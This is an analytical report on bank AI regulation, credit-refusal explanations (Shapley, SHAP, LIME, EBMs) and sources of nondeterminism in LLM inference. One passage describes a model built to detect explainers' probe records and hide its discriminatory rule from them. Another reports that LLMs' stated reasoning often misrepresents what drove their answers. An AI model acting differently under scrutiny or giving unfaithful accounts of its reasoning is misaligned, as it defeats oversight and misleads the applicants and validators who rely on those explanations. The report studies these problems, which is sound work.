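Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no enforceable standards either. According to the law firm's summary, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for generative systems, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to a system's non-determinism, among other things. So the OCC treats varying output as something a bank should plan for, rather than requiring identical outputs. Explainability is one of the factors a bank could weigh when it classifies a system's risk.

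The agencies also promised a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". More than seven months later, they do not appear to have issued it. The list in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) runs to 2 December and does not include it.

By June, examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). A small state bank may therefore face more specific questions about its chatbot than SR 26-2 would have prompted.

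### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Outside the rules for capital models, the clearest request for reproducible results is in the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23. It has applied since 17 May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models for capital, and it covers their other models too. A bank's documentation should allow an independent expert to understand a model, identify its main assumptions and limitations, and replicate its parameter estimates and results. For the 400 trees, that means keeping the training data and the random seed as well as the trees.

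The statement sets no tolerance and doesn't require bit-for-bit identity. For a vendor's model, the PRA wants documentation detailed enough to validate the bank's use of it. This doesn't require the bank to replicate the model's training, which no bank could do for a commercial LLM. The PRA also treats a lack of explainability as a source of model complexity, and more complex models get closer scrutiny. These expectations aren't law in themselves, but the PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, and it can use the statement when judging whether the bank meets binding rules on risk control.

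Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final guideline E-23 on 11 September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Until then, a narrower guideline from 2017 applies to deposit-takers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who also published in September 2025, worked from the 2023 draft. They read it as requiring that an AI model be explainable in how it reached an outcome, and as expecting validators to make sure that the relevant people could understand it. That requirement is stronger than any still in the US guidance.

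The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The proposal covers all financial institutions and includes generative AI and agents, which US supervisors left out. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once the MAS issued the final text. The proposed controls include explainability, in proportion to how much is at stake. In a 2024 review of banks' practices, the MAS listed reproducibility and auditability among the things banks paid more attention to when developing AI. It also found a general lack of established methods for explaining what generative AI produces.

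### Trading explanations for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, at the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, think that guidance of this kind requires more explainability than complex models can provide. Few of the texts they reviewed mention explainability, but most seem to require it implicitly. Under these texts, boards should understand the models well enough to challenge them, documents should set out a model's logic, validators should judge whether the concept is sound, and business staff should be able to question odd results. A strict supervisor could conclude from these requirements that a bank may not use a deep neural network for anything important. Risk tiers make the problem worse, because a model that nobody can explain gets a high risk rating, which brings more demands for explanation.

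Their more modest proposals are that supervisors could set explainability standards according to how a model is used, require several explanation methods instead of one, and make developers justify a complex model against a simpler alternative across a range of scenarios. They also propose a bolder step, a waiver that would let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent repeatability tests, continuous monitoring, human oversight, and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. For capital calculations, supervisors could limit such models to certain kinds of exposure or apply a stricter output floor.

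The strict reading is probably unrealistic in the United States. SR 11-7 accepted benchmarking and sensitivity analysis for vendor models whose inner workings the bank couldn't see, so it cannot have required full understanding in every case. Banks have also used boosted trees for years without supervisors forcing them to stop. SR 26-2 now grants much of the concession by letting validators choose benchmarking over interpretability, without any of the institute's safeguards. The argument has more force in places like the Emirates, where the text itself is strict.

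A more basic objection is that the trade-off may not exist. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note a 2023 report by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute arguing that complex models don't always predict better. For credit scoring, several studies have found readable models about as accurate as complex ones. But this weakens the case for the waiver less than it seems to, because a bank whose complex model predicts no better wouldn't qualify for it.

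The harder problem is proving that a model is better. This is easy for card fraud, because customers dispute false charges within weeks. A bank can soon tell whether a graph neural network catches 90 frauds in a hundred where the old rules caught 75, and a customer whose payment it wrongly blocks can sort that out by telephone, so a waiver seems reasonable. Corporate default is harder to judge because few companies fail in good years. Without a recession, a model can look superior for a decade because it has not been tested in one. An explanation is most valuable here, since it might reveal that the model relies on something a recession would change. The institute's proposal would be stronger if it made the waiver depend on quick feedback, because that is where performance can stand in for explanation.

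The safeguards also differ in quality. Repeatability tests would catch a model that gives different outputs for the same input, but not one that has learned to consistently treat a missing income figure as a good sign. Human oversight is weak if the overseer sees only a score, though someone who also has the payslips and the company's accounts can still disagree with it. Circuit breakers help only with failures that somebody anticipated.

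A stricter output floor is cruder than the other options but probably the best of them for capital. Suppose the bank whose loans all resemble the €10 million loan to a manufacturer has a model that wrongly puts the PD at 0.5% instead of 2%. The correct capital is about €817,000 per loan, and Basel's 72.5% floor requires the bank to hold at least €580,000. A 90% floor for unexplained models (the institute suggests no figure) would raise that to €720,000 and cut the shortfall from €237,000 to €97,000, without anyone having to understand the model.

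The stricter floor would raise capital requirements even for banks whose models are accurate. If the PD really is 1%, the formula requires €656,000 of capital, while the stricter floor would require €720,000. Banks would then have little incentive to build good models for safe borrowers, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want to preserve that incentive. They accept this as a compromise.

A capital floor also does not help people who are refused a loan. A supervisor's guidance cannot waive a statute, so a US lender allowed to use a less explainable model would still have to give every refused applicant specific and accurate reasons. In practice, this permission would be most useful for fraud alerts, trading and capital calculations, and least useful for consumer credit.

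## Computing the reasons for a score, and how stable they are

A lender that refuses someone because of a score has to work out which facts about the applicant lowered the score. This takes one subtraction per fact with a scorecard, but a model made of 400 boosted trees requires an explanation method. The reasons can then depend on the method, its settings and the approved applicants that the lender uses for comparison, even if the score stays the same.

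### Reading reasons off a scorecard

The points on a scorecard usually come from a logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each fact to estimate the log-odds of default. Developers sort each fact into categories, such as "five or more overdrafts in a year", and give each category a weight of evidence. This is the natural logarithm of the share of defaulters in the category divided by the share of repayers in it. If 12% of defaulters and 3% of repayers had five or more overdrafts, the weight is ln 4, or about 1.39. The regression multiplies each weight by a coefficient, and the lender rescales the results into points.

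Because the score is a sum, the gap between a refused applicant and an approved one is also a sum. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the model-risk group at Wells Fargo, write the contribution of fact *k* as

$$E_k = b_k\,(x_k^D - x_k^A)$$

where *b* is the coefficient, *D* marks the declined applicant and *A* the approved one. On the personal-loan scorecard with a pass mark of 600, seven overdrafts cost the applicant 40 points compared with people who had just passed. They would have cost 40 points whatever the applicant's debts were.

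This is convenient for explanations but describes risk crudely. According to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), using 85% of a credit limit gets the same weight of evidence whether the borrower has a clean 15-year history or a two-year history with recent missed payments.

### Dividing a score among three facts

Boosted trees can treat those two people differently. A tree might check debts first and check overdrafts only if the debts are high, so an overdraft no longer has a fixed effect on the score that the lender can look up.

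Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with decision trees that use only three facts, to keep the arithmetic short. The applicant spends 46% of income on debt payments, had seven overdrafts and has been in the job for eight months. The trees put the probability of default at 31%, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. For comparison, the lender picks an approved applicant with debt payments of 30%, one overdraft and five years in the job. It then copies every possible combination of the refused applicant's facts into the approved applicant's record and scores each result.

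| Facts copied from the refused applicant | Log-odds of default | Probability of default |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Debts | −2.6 | 6.9% |
| Overdrafts | −2.4 | 8.3% |
| Job | −2.8 | 5.7% |
| Debts and overdrafts | −1.2 | 23.1% |
| Debts and job | −2.3 | 9.1% |
| Overdrafts and job | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| All three | −0.8 | 31.0% |

On their own the overdrafts add 0.6 to the log-odds. If the high debts are already in the record, they add 1.4. Both figures are correct, and nothing in the model favours either as "the" contribution of the overdrafts. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, averages over every order in which the facts could enter the record:

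$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{k\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all *n* facts, S is a set of facts already copied, |S| is their number, and f(S) is the model's log-odds for the resulting record. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact *k*. For three facts it equals 1/3 when *k* enters at the start or the end and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can enter in the middle. For the overdrafts this gives

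$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1.4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1.5) = 1.05$$

The same calculation gives 0.85 for the debts and 0.30 for the job. The three values add up to 2.2, the whole gap between the two applicants' scores. The overdrafts become the main reason for the refusal. Nair and colleagues proposed this version, called baseline Shapley, for refusal notices. It requires only repeated runs of the model.

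A Shapley value does not show what the applicant would have had to change. The table shows that with one overdraft instead of seven, and the same debts and job, the applicant's default probability would have been 9.1% and the lender would have approved the loan. Subtracting the overdrafts' Shapley value of 1.05 from the applicant's log-odds gives a probability of 13.6%, which wrongly suggests that the lender would have refused anyway.

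### The choice of reference applicant

The lender could just as well have compared the applicant with someone it approved despite seven overdrafts, with debt payments of 30% and five years in the job. That person's default probability is 8.3%. Both applicants have seven overdrafts, so overdrafts explain none of the difference between them. The Shapley values become 1.25 for the debts and 0.35 for the job, and the notice no longer lists overdrafts, which were previously the main reason.

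Nair and colleagues describe several ways to choose a reference. Lenders commonly use one with the best or nearly the best value of every fact, though Nair and colleagues suggest that medians are arguably more reasonable. The most helpful reference for the applicant is the nearest point at which the lender would have said yes. But that point differs between applicants and depends on a boundary the lender has only estimated.

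To measure how much the choice of comparison group matters, Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit-bureau records in five runs and explained 400 refusals in each. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 randomly chosen people who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 narrow passers whom the trees treated most like that applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of the applicants.

One of these applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. Compared with the random group, the missed payments contributed 1.87 to a total gap of 1.76, which other facts in the applicant's favour had reduced. Card use contributed −0.07, because the random group also used 53% of its limits on average. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but the group used only 27% of its limits. Compared with this group, the applicant's missed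 payments contributed only 0.61, while card use contributed 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

Both explanations correctly account for a real difference in scores, and Regulation B gives lenders some choice of comparison group. A lender could abuse that choice by picking the group that produces the less embarrassing reason, so it should choose the group in advance and record the choice with the model.

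The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit history added 0.40 to the risk compared with the random group. The simulation included a deliberate rule that made short credit histories safer for heavy borrowers, and the Shapley values reflected it accurately. A notice that gave "length of credit history" as a reason would still have confused this applicant.

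### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The number of combinations grows from eight with three facts to more than a million with 20. SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, makes Shapley values practical for models of that size. It usually averages over a background sample of applicants instead of using a single reference. A 2024 survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that UK financial firms used SHAP and simpler rankings of feature importance more widely than any other explanation methods.

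KernelSHAP works with any model. It randomly samples combinations of features, runs the model on each and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of combinations sampled, so a lender needs four times as many to halve the typical error. *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (2021) explains a sample of only 100 loans, instead of the more than 100,000 originally planned, because KernelSHAP was too slow.

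TreeSHAP works only with decision trees. Each tree tests only a few facts about an applicant, so many combinations end in the same leaf, and the algorithm can calculate each leaf's share without listing the combinations one by one. The number of steps grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 400 trees with 16 leaves each and a depth of four, it is on the order of 100,000. The result is exact and involves no random sampling. But the two common versions of TreeSHAP fill in missing facts differently and can give different values, so the lender has to record which one it used.

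### Thirty explanations of the same score

Zhou and colleagues tested how much KernelSHAP's random sampling affects its explanations. They trained boosted-tree models on two public datasets, one with 1,000 German borrowers and 20 features, the other with 30,000 credit-card customers and 23 features. For 50 applicants from each dataset, they kept the model fixed and ran each explainer 30 times with different seeds. They compared the top three reasons from each run using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of reasons two lists share by the number of distinct reasons across both.

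| Explainer | German borrowers: mean overlap | Pairs that differ | Card customers: mean overlap | Pairs that differ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KernelSHAP, 100 samples | 0.76 | 48% | 0.71 | 58% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.91 | 18% | 0.84 | 32% |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 samples | 0.93 | 14% | 0.88 | 24% |
| KernelSHAP, 5,000 samples | 0.97 | 6% | 0.93 | 14% |
| TreeSHAP | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

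The overlaps come from the paper, and the percentages follow from them if lists that differ do so by only one reason. Two such lists share two of the four reasons they contain between them, so their overlap is 0.5, and a mean overlap of 0.76 means that 48% of pairs differ. Zhou and colleagues interpret 0.76 as meaning that about one run in four gives a different set of reasons, which would be right only if differing lists had no reasons in common. That is implausible for repeated explanations of one score, so the instability at 100 samples is probably about twice as high as they say.

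However, 100 samples is a very low setting. The paper calls it a commonly used default, but the standard SHAP software takes about 2,090 samples for a model with 20 features unless the user changes the number. At that setting, the share of differing pairs should be between 6% and 14% for the German borrowers. Drawing combinations in complementary pairs also reduces the number of samples needed. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work by Covert and Lee, who found that ordinary KernelSHAP needed 7 to 13 times as many samples as this variant on the German data.

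The averages also don't show how the instability is spread across applicants. Perhaps most applicants get the same reasons every time, while a few, whose third and fourth reasons are almost tied, get different ones on nearly every run. A lender would want to know which applicants those are, since it could give them four reasons.

### Retraining the model

In the caption to a chart of the same experiment, Zhou and colleagues write that mid-ranked features in the card data moved by up to "25 rank positions". There are only 23 features, so none can move more than 22 positions. The number 25 does appear in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025), which the survey cites and which uses the same card data, so the figure in the caption may come from there.

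Lin and Wang turned categories such as "two months late in September" into separate yes-or-no features, 79 in all, and trained 100 models that differed only in their seeds. For each model, they ranked the features by their total effect on all customers. One feature, which records whether a customer was carrying a balance in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15 to 61. The survey attributes this spread partly to sampling, but the experiment varied the model's training, not the explainer's draws. TreeSHAP would not remove the spread, because each of the 100 models has its own exact Shapley values.

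Most of the ranking hardly changed between models. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from zero to one, was 0.98 across all the rankings. The models were almost equally accurate, so a validator who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed any difference among them.

Zhou and colleagues say that mid-ranked features are the most likely to appear in refusal notices. This seems unlikely for features ranked between 15th and 61st overall, because a notice seldom gives more than four reasons, although a feature that matters little across all customers can matter a great deal for one of them. Lin and Wang did not examine individual refusals, but Sudjianto and Burakov did in a simulation. When they replaced one brand of boosting software with another and kept the reference applicants fixed, the leading reason stayed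 the same for 94% to 97% of applicants. They had sorted related features into six groups, which probably helped, since two features in the same group can swap places without changing the reason.

### Disagreement between methods

A lender could keep the same model and seed and still get different reasons by changing the explanation method. LIME, another widely used explainer, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and fits a simple linear model to their scores. The linear model describes how the trees score records similar to the applicant's. Nair and colleagues point out that this is little use for explaining a refusal if the most similar approved applicant has a very different record.

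Each method also contains assumptions that a lender can easily overlook. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that LIME and SHAP are sensitive to the choice of neighbourhood or background data. Counterfactual methods, which look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, depend on how the software measures the size of a change and which facts it allows to change. The applicant with seven overdrafts could have got the loan either with one overdraft or with lower debts and a longer time in the job, and software has no neutral way to decide which change is smaller.

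Even methods from the same family can disagree widely about one feature. In their simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov measured how well each part of a credit record separates defaulters from everyone else. Outstanding instalment debt scored 0.68 on its own but only 0.01 once the rest of the record was known, because missed payments and heavy card use already revealed most of the same stress. Averaged over every order in which the parts could be added, as in a Shapley value, it scored 0.24. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that none of these figures is itself a reason for a refusal, but a validator who asks how much instalment debt matters could get any of the three.

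According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, there is no accepted way to establish which explanation is correct. This applies to the choice between methods, but once a lender has settled on a method, a model and a reference, the Shapley values are fixed, and a validator can check KernelSHAP's estimates against them.

### Repeatable but misleading explanations

Fixing KernelSHAP's seed would raise the overlap between runs to 1.00 at any number of samples, but the explanations would be no more accurate, because every run would repeat the same sampling error. Repeatability is easy to measure, but whether the stated reasons are the real ones matters more to a refused applicant.

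In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could exploit the difference. LIME and KernelSHAP test a model on artificial records, some of them impossible, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The lender trains a detector to recognise these records, then uses a model that discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to the artificial ones. The explanation mostly reflects the harmless rule. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of the experiments on financial data, the attack pushed the feature that drove the decisions out of the top ranks in 85% to 100% of test cases. Rerunning the explainer would produce the same reassuring result. Exact Shapley values don't prevent this if they also average over artificial records. A validator has a better chance of catching the lender by comparing its decisions on similar real applicants.

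An honest lender can run into a milder form of this problem. If software replaces an applicant's card balance but not the limit or the percentage used, the model scores a card that cannot exist. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by always replacing all three together.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested whether the reasons LLMs state for their predictions are the real ones. They gave four small open LLMs financial data and asked them to predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licences. They used SHAP values to estimate whether each feature pushed the predictions up, down or neither way. They also asked the LLMs what effect each feature would have. On average, the stated effects matched the estimated ones for 25% to 57% of the features, depending on the LLM and the wording of the question. Guessing at random among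 the three answers would match 33%.

These LLMs were poor at the task (one did little better than a coin toss), and much stronger ones are now available. AlMarri and colleagues also asked about features in general, not about particular decisions, and their SHAP values were rough estimates. They suspect the mismatch arises because an LLM describes a feature from the ordinary meaning of its name, whatever role the feature played in the predictions. That explanation is still plausible for larger LLMs. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) found a related difference. A higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in a boosted-tree model but lowered it in the LLMs. Most people would expect the LLMs' pattern, so a reader might easily accept it as an explanation of the tree model's score.

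### The case that current methods cannot comply

In *Position*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that no current method can meet the explainability requirements for financial systems built on LLMs. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute because the number of combinations doubles with every token in the prompt. LIME ranks the reasons differently when rerun on the same input. An LLM's written reasoning does not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. In one set of experiments, only 1 of 426 biased answers acknowledged the feature that had biased it. Guo and colleagues call the current situation "regulatory compliance theater" and want either much better ways of interpreting LLMs or limits on where firms may use them.

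The evidence on written reasoning is strong and should rule out refusal notices that merely repeat the reasons an LLM gave. The point about Shapley values is weaker, because a lender needs to know how much the overdrafts mattered, not how much each token did. If the prompt contains five facts about the applicant, the lender has to run 32 combinations, perhaps several times each if the LLM's answers vary. AlMarri and colleagues also worked with whole features, but with up to 20 of them they had to sample the combinations.

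Guo and colleagues cite more than $5 trillion of outstanding US consumer credit to show what is at stake. But that figure covers loans that lenders approved, whereas most notices go to people they turned down, and when the ECB held its workshops, none of the 13 banks used generative AI to score credit. The paper also treats six regulatory frameworks as a legal mandate, although several are mostly guidance.

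They consider several counterarguments, including outcome-based regulation and hybrid systems. Under outcome-based regulation, supervisors would judge a system mainly by its results, as in the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with finance professionals, similarly recommends that duties to explain vary with the risk, the audience and the use. But a US lender would still have to give each refused applicant specific reasons.

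The hybrid design avoids more of the paper's objections. An LLM reads the payslips and bank statements and fills in a form, and a scorecard or a set of decision trees then makes the decision. The reasons come from the scorecard or trees, and an employee can compare the form with the documents. If the LLM misreads an income figure, the stated reason will be factually wrong, but the applicant can see the error and dispute it.

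### Models that need no separate explainer

Alternatively, a lender can choose a model whose reasons it can read directly. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a set of boosted trees, each of which can use only one feature. Training goes through the features many times, and all the trees for a feature add up to one curve, which the lender can store as a lookup table. The score is the sum of the values from these tables. The lender can then compute the reasons by subtraction, as with a scorecard, but the curves can take almost any shape that the data support.

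With one feature per tree, the model could not learn that overdrafts are worse for someone with high debts. EBMs therefore usually add tables for selected pairs of features. Such a model could exactly reproduce the eight scores of the applicant with seven overdrafts. The overdrafts alone add 0.6, their combination with high debts adds another 0.8, and their combination with the new job adds 0.1. If the lender splits each pair's effect equally, the overdrafts get 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 1.05, the same as before.

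How much this reduces accuracy depends on how often three or more features jointly affect risk. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the formula for the true risk combines at most two features at a time, so an EBM with the right pairs could match it. The studies of readable models cited in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* are also encouraging, but less specific. Zhou and colleagues recommend EBMs but did not include them in their experiment, so a bank would have to run its own comparison.

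An EBM removes the sampling problem and much of the dispute over methods, but the reasons still depend on the reference applicant and can still change when the bank retrains the model. If two features carry nearly the same information, such as total debt and monthly debt payments, most of the effect may be assigned to the first in one training run and to the second in the next. A model with 60 curves and 40 pair tables is also too large for anyone to take in at once. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules. The lender can explain each refusal exactly, but a board member would find the whole model little easier to understand than the trees.

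## Why the same input can produce a different output

Even an exact explanation method gives the same reasons twice only if the model gives the same output twice. The output can differ even when the model and the application are unchanged. One cause is rounding, because a difference in the last digit of a sum can lead an LLM to produce a different sentence.

### From the last digit to a different word

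Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of addition can affect a total. In double precision, the format most spreadsheets use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Repeating the addition in the same order gives the same total every time.

LLMs usually work with far fewer digits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again.

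To score the possible next tokens, an LLM computes many sums, each with thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) can divide a long sum among its many cores. One core might add 4,096 numbers in sequence, or four cores might add 1,024 each and then combine their subtotals. The second method groups the additions differently, so the rounded total may differ slightly, and the next layer of the model works with the altered number.

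This usually has no visible effect, because one token is well ahead of the rest. Yuan and colleagues show what can happen in a near-tie, using a model that answered the same question under two set-ups and always took the highest-scoring token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have". The ratios imply that the raw score of "know" fell by 0.125 relative to the other leading tokens, while the differences among those tokens' scores stayed the same. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step probably decided the word. An LLM chooses each token based on all the earlier ones, so everything after that word could change too.

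Boosted trees are much less sensitive to the order of addition. The manufacturer whose log-odds of −4.27 put it in grade 5 was about 0.015 away from grade 6. Suppose two computers add the outputs of the 400 trees in different orders, using 32-bit numbers. As long as the running total stays between −8 and 8, each addition is off by at most 0.00000024 and the whole sum by at most about 0.0001, so reordering the trees could not have changed the grade.

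### Why temperature zero and a fixed seed don't suffice

At temperature zero, an LLM always picks the highest-scoring token, but rounding can change which token that is. A seed fixes the random draws but not the token probabilities. Suppose the temperature is 1, so the LLM uses the percentages above unchanged, and the seed produces a draw of 0.48. The LLM picks "know" if the draw is below that token's probability, and "have" covers the next range of draws. In the first run, the probability of "know" is 0.4975, so the LLM picks "know". In the second, it is 0.4664, so the same draw selects "have".

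Yuan and colleagues tested four small LLMs at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests the computer processes together). On the 30 problems of a US mathematics competition, the accuracy of the least stable LLM had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was only 1 point, partly because differences average out over more questions. The two LLMs that did not write out long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the competition. Long answers vary more because they contain more near-ties and because an early change has more text to affect.

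Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed the variation on the competition and nearly all of it on the larger set. The added precision makes near-ties much rarer but doesn't guarantee identical output. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the model's weights in 16 bits to save memory and doing the arithmetic in 32 bits.

### The other requests in the batch

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, shows that the timing of the cores is rarely why an LLM's output varies, though engineers often blame it. Timing would matter if each core added its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finished, because the order of addition would then depend on which core was fastest. The programs that LLMs use to generate text almost never combine subtotals that way. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000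 times gets exactly the same result every time, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers.

A server hardly ever receives the same set of requests twice. It processes requests from many users in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums for its share of the requests. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software divides each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition. A bank that sends the same prompt at noon and at midnight can therefore get two different answers because of other customers' traffic, even though no data passes between the customers.

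Thinking Machines Lab sent an open LLM with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so the LLM was still reproducible in the weaker sense at that point, though it had almost 900 tokens of each answer left to generate.

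The company's fix is a set of batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel divides a sum the same way whatever the batch size. The hardest case is attention, the step in which an LLM weighs the earlier tokens. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to keep four cores busy, and into a different number of pieces at another time. The new kernel always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

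They also made the server slower. A test that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. Soon afterwards, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source program for running LLMs, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's improved version. The comparison is loose because LMSYS tested with much longer answers and left the slowest of three attention programs out of its average. At the time, LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

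### Splitting a model across several processors

Large LLMs often do not fit on one GPU, and operators also split smaller ones across several GPUs to make them faster. The usual method, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU a slice of the weights in every layer. Some slices produce complete sums, which the software places side by side, while others produce only part of each sum, and the GPUs must add these parts together. Changing the number of GPUs therefore changes the order of addition, even with batch-invariant kernels.

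Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran the open LLM Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by more than 4%, or little more than one problem in 30. The wording varied far more. Even with a fixed random seed, each problem produced 12 differently worded answers across the 12 combinations of four GPU counts and three batch sizes. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.9. These kernels gave consistent answers across batch sizes on one GPU or on two, where the two partial results have the same sum in either order, but not on four or eight.

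To solve this, Zhang and colleagues add the subtotals in a fixed tree order across all the GPUs. If a sum has eight subtotals, the software always adds the first to the second, the third to the fourth and so on, then combines the pairs into two halves, then adds the halves. The numbers are grouped the same way whether one GPU does all the steps or four GPUs each start with one pair, so every set-up gave the same answer.

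| Kernels | Output no longer depends on | Test with Qwen3-8B | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved version | Batch size | 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens on one GPU | 62% |
| LMSYS, all three attention programs | Batch size | 256 answers of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens on one GPU | 24–55% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Batch size and number of GPUs | 64 requests at a time on four GPUs | 22–63% |

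None of these kernels guarantees the same output on a different type of GPU. Zhang and colleagues list the GPU's design as a separate source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a new version of the hardware or software may produce a different value, but will produce that same value on every run.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect on a financial task. They gave three small open LLMs 100 synthetic narratives from suspicious-activity reports, which banks file when they suspect money laundering, and had them extract details such as names. They set the temperature to zero, used one, two or four GPUs, and ran each set-up ten times. All ten runs of each set-up matched exactly, but only 82% to 85% of the outputs, depending on the LLM, were identical on one GPU and on four.

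The lists of extracted names and other entities still overlapped by 96% to 99% on average, but these averages include identical outputs. For the LLM with the lowest overlap, 18% of the outputs differed, and the overlap among those must have been only about 78% to bring the average down to 96%. A missing name could matter in an investigation, though real reports and larger LLMs might give different results.

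The exact matches within each set-up also suggest that the timing of the cores is not the main cause of the variation, because timing should have made the ten runs differ among themselves. Zhou and colleagues partly blame timing, although they also cite Thinking Machines Lab's explanation. The runs probably matched because the server received the same requests in the same batches each time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a busy server with changing traffic would behave. Timing is a more plausible cause in graph neural networks, which often add messages from neighbouring nodes to a shared total in whatever order the cores finish.

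### A second run or a second training

Zhou and colleagues also report that 22.8% to 30% of labels flipped in a fraud-detection experiment. Most of this variation comes from retraining the model, so an examiner who replays decisions should see far fewer of them change.

The experiment used a public dataset of about 203,000 Bitcoin transactions, of which about 2% are known to be illicit. Zhou and colleagues trained three types of graph neural network with 50 seeds, on ten divisions of the data into training and test sets. A seed sets the random weights from which training starts, so each seed produces a somewhat different network. Across the seeds, the label changed for 22.8% of the transactions with GraphSAGE, 28.5% with GAT and 30% with GCN.

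GCN had the most flips, even though it processes the whole graph at once and does no random sampling when it runs. With its weights frozen, it should have given the same label nearly every time. GraphSAGE looks at only a random sample of each transaction's neighbours, so some of its flips may come from sampling during the run. But Zhou and colleagues also compared the networks' internal descriptions of the transactions and found that the starting weights mattered more than the sampling. Their summary table is wrong to list random sampling as the cause of the 30% and deterministic calculation as the remedy, because the 30% is GCN's result and GCN doesn't sample.

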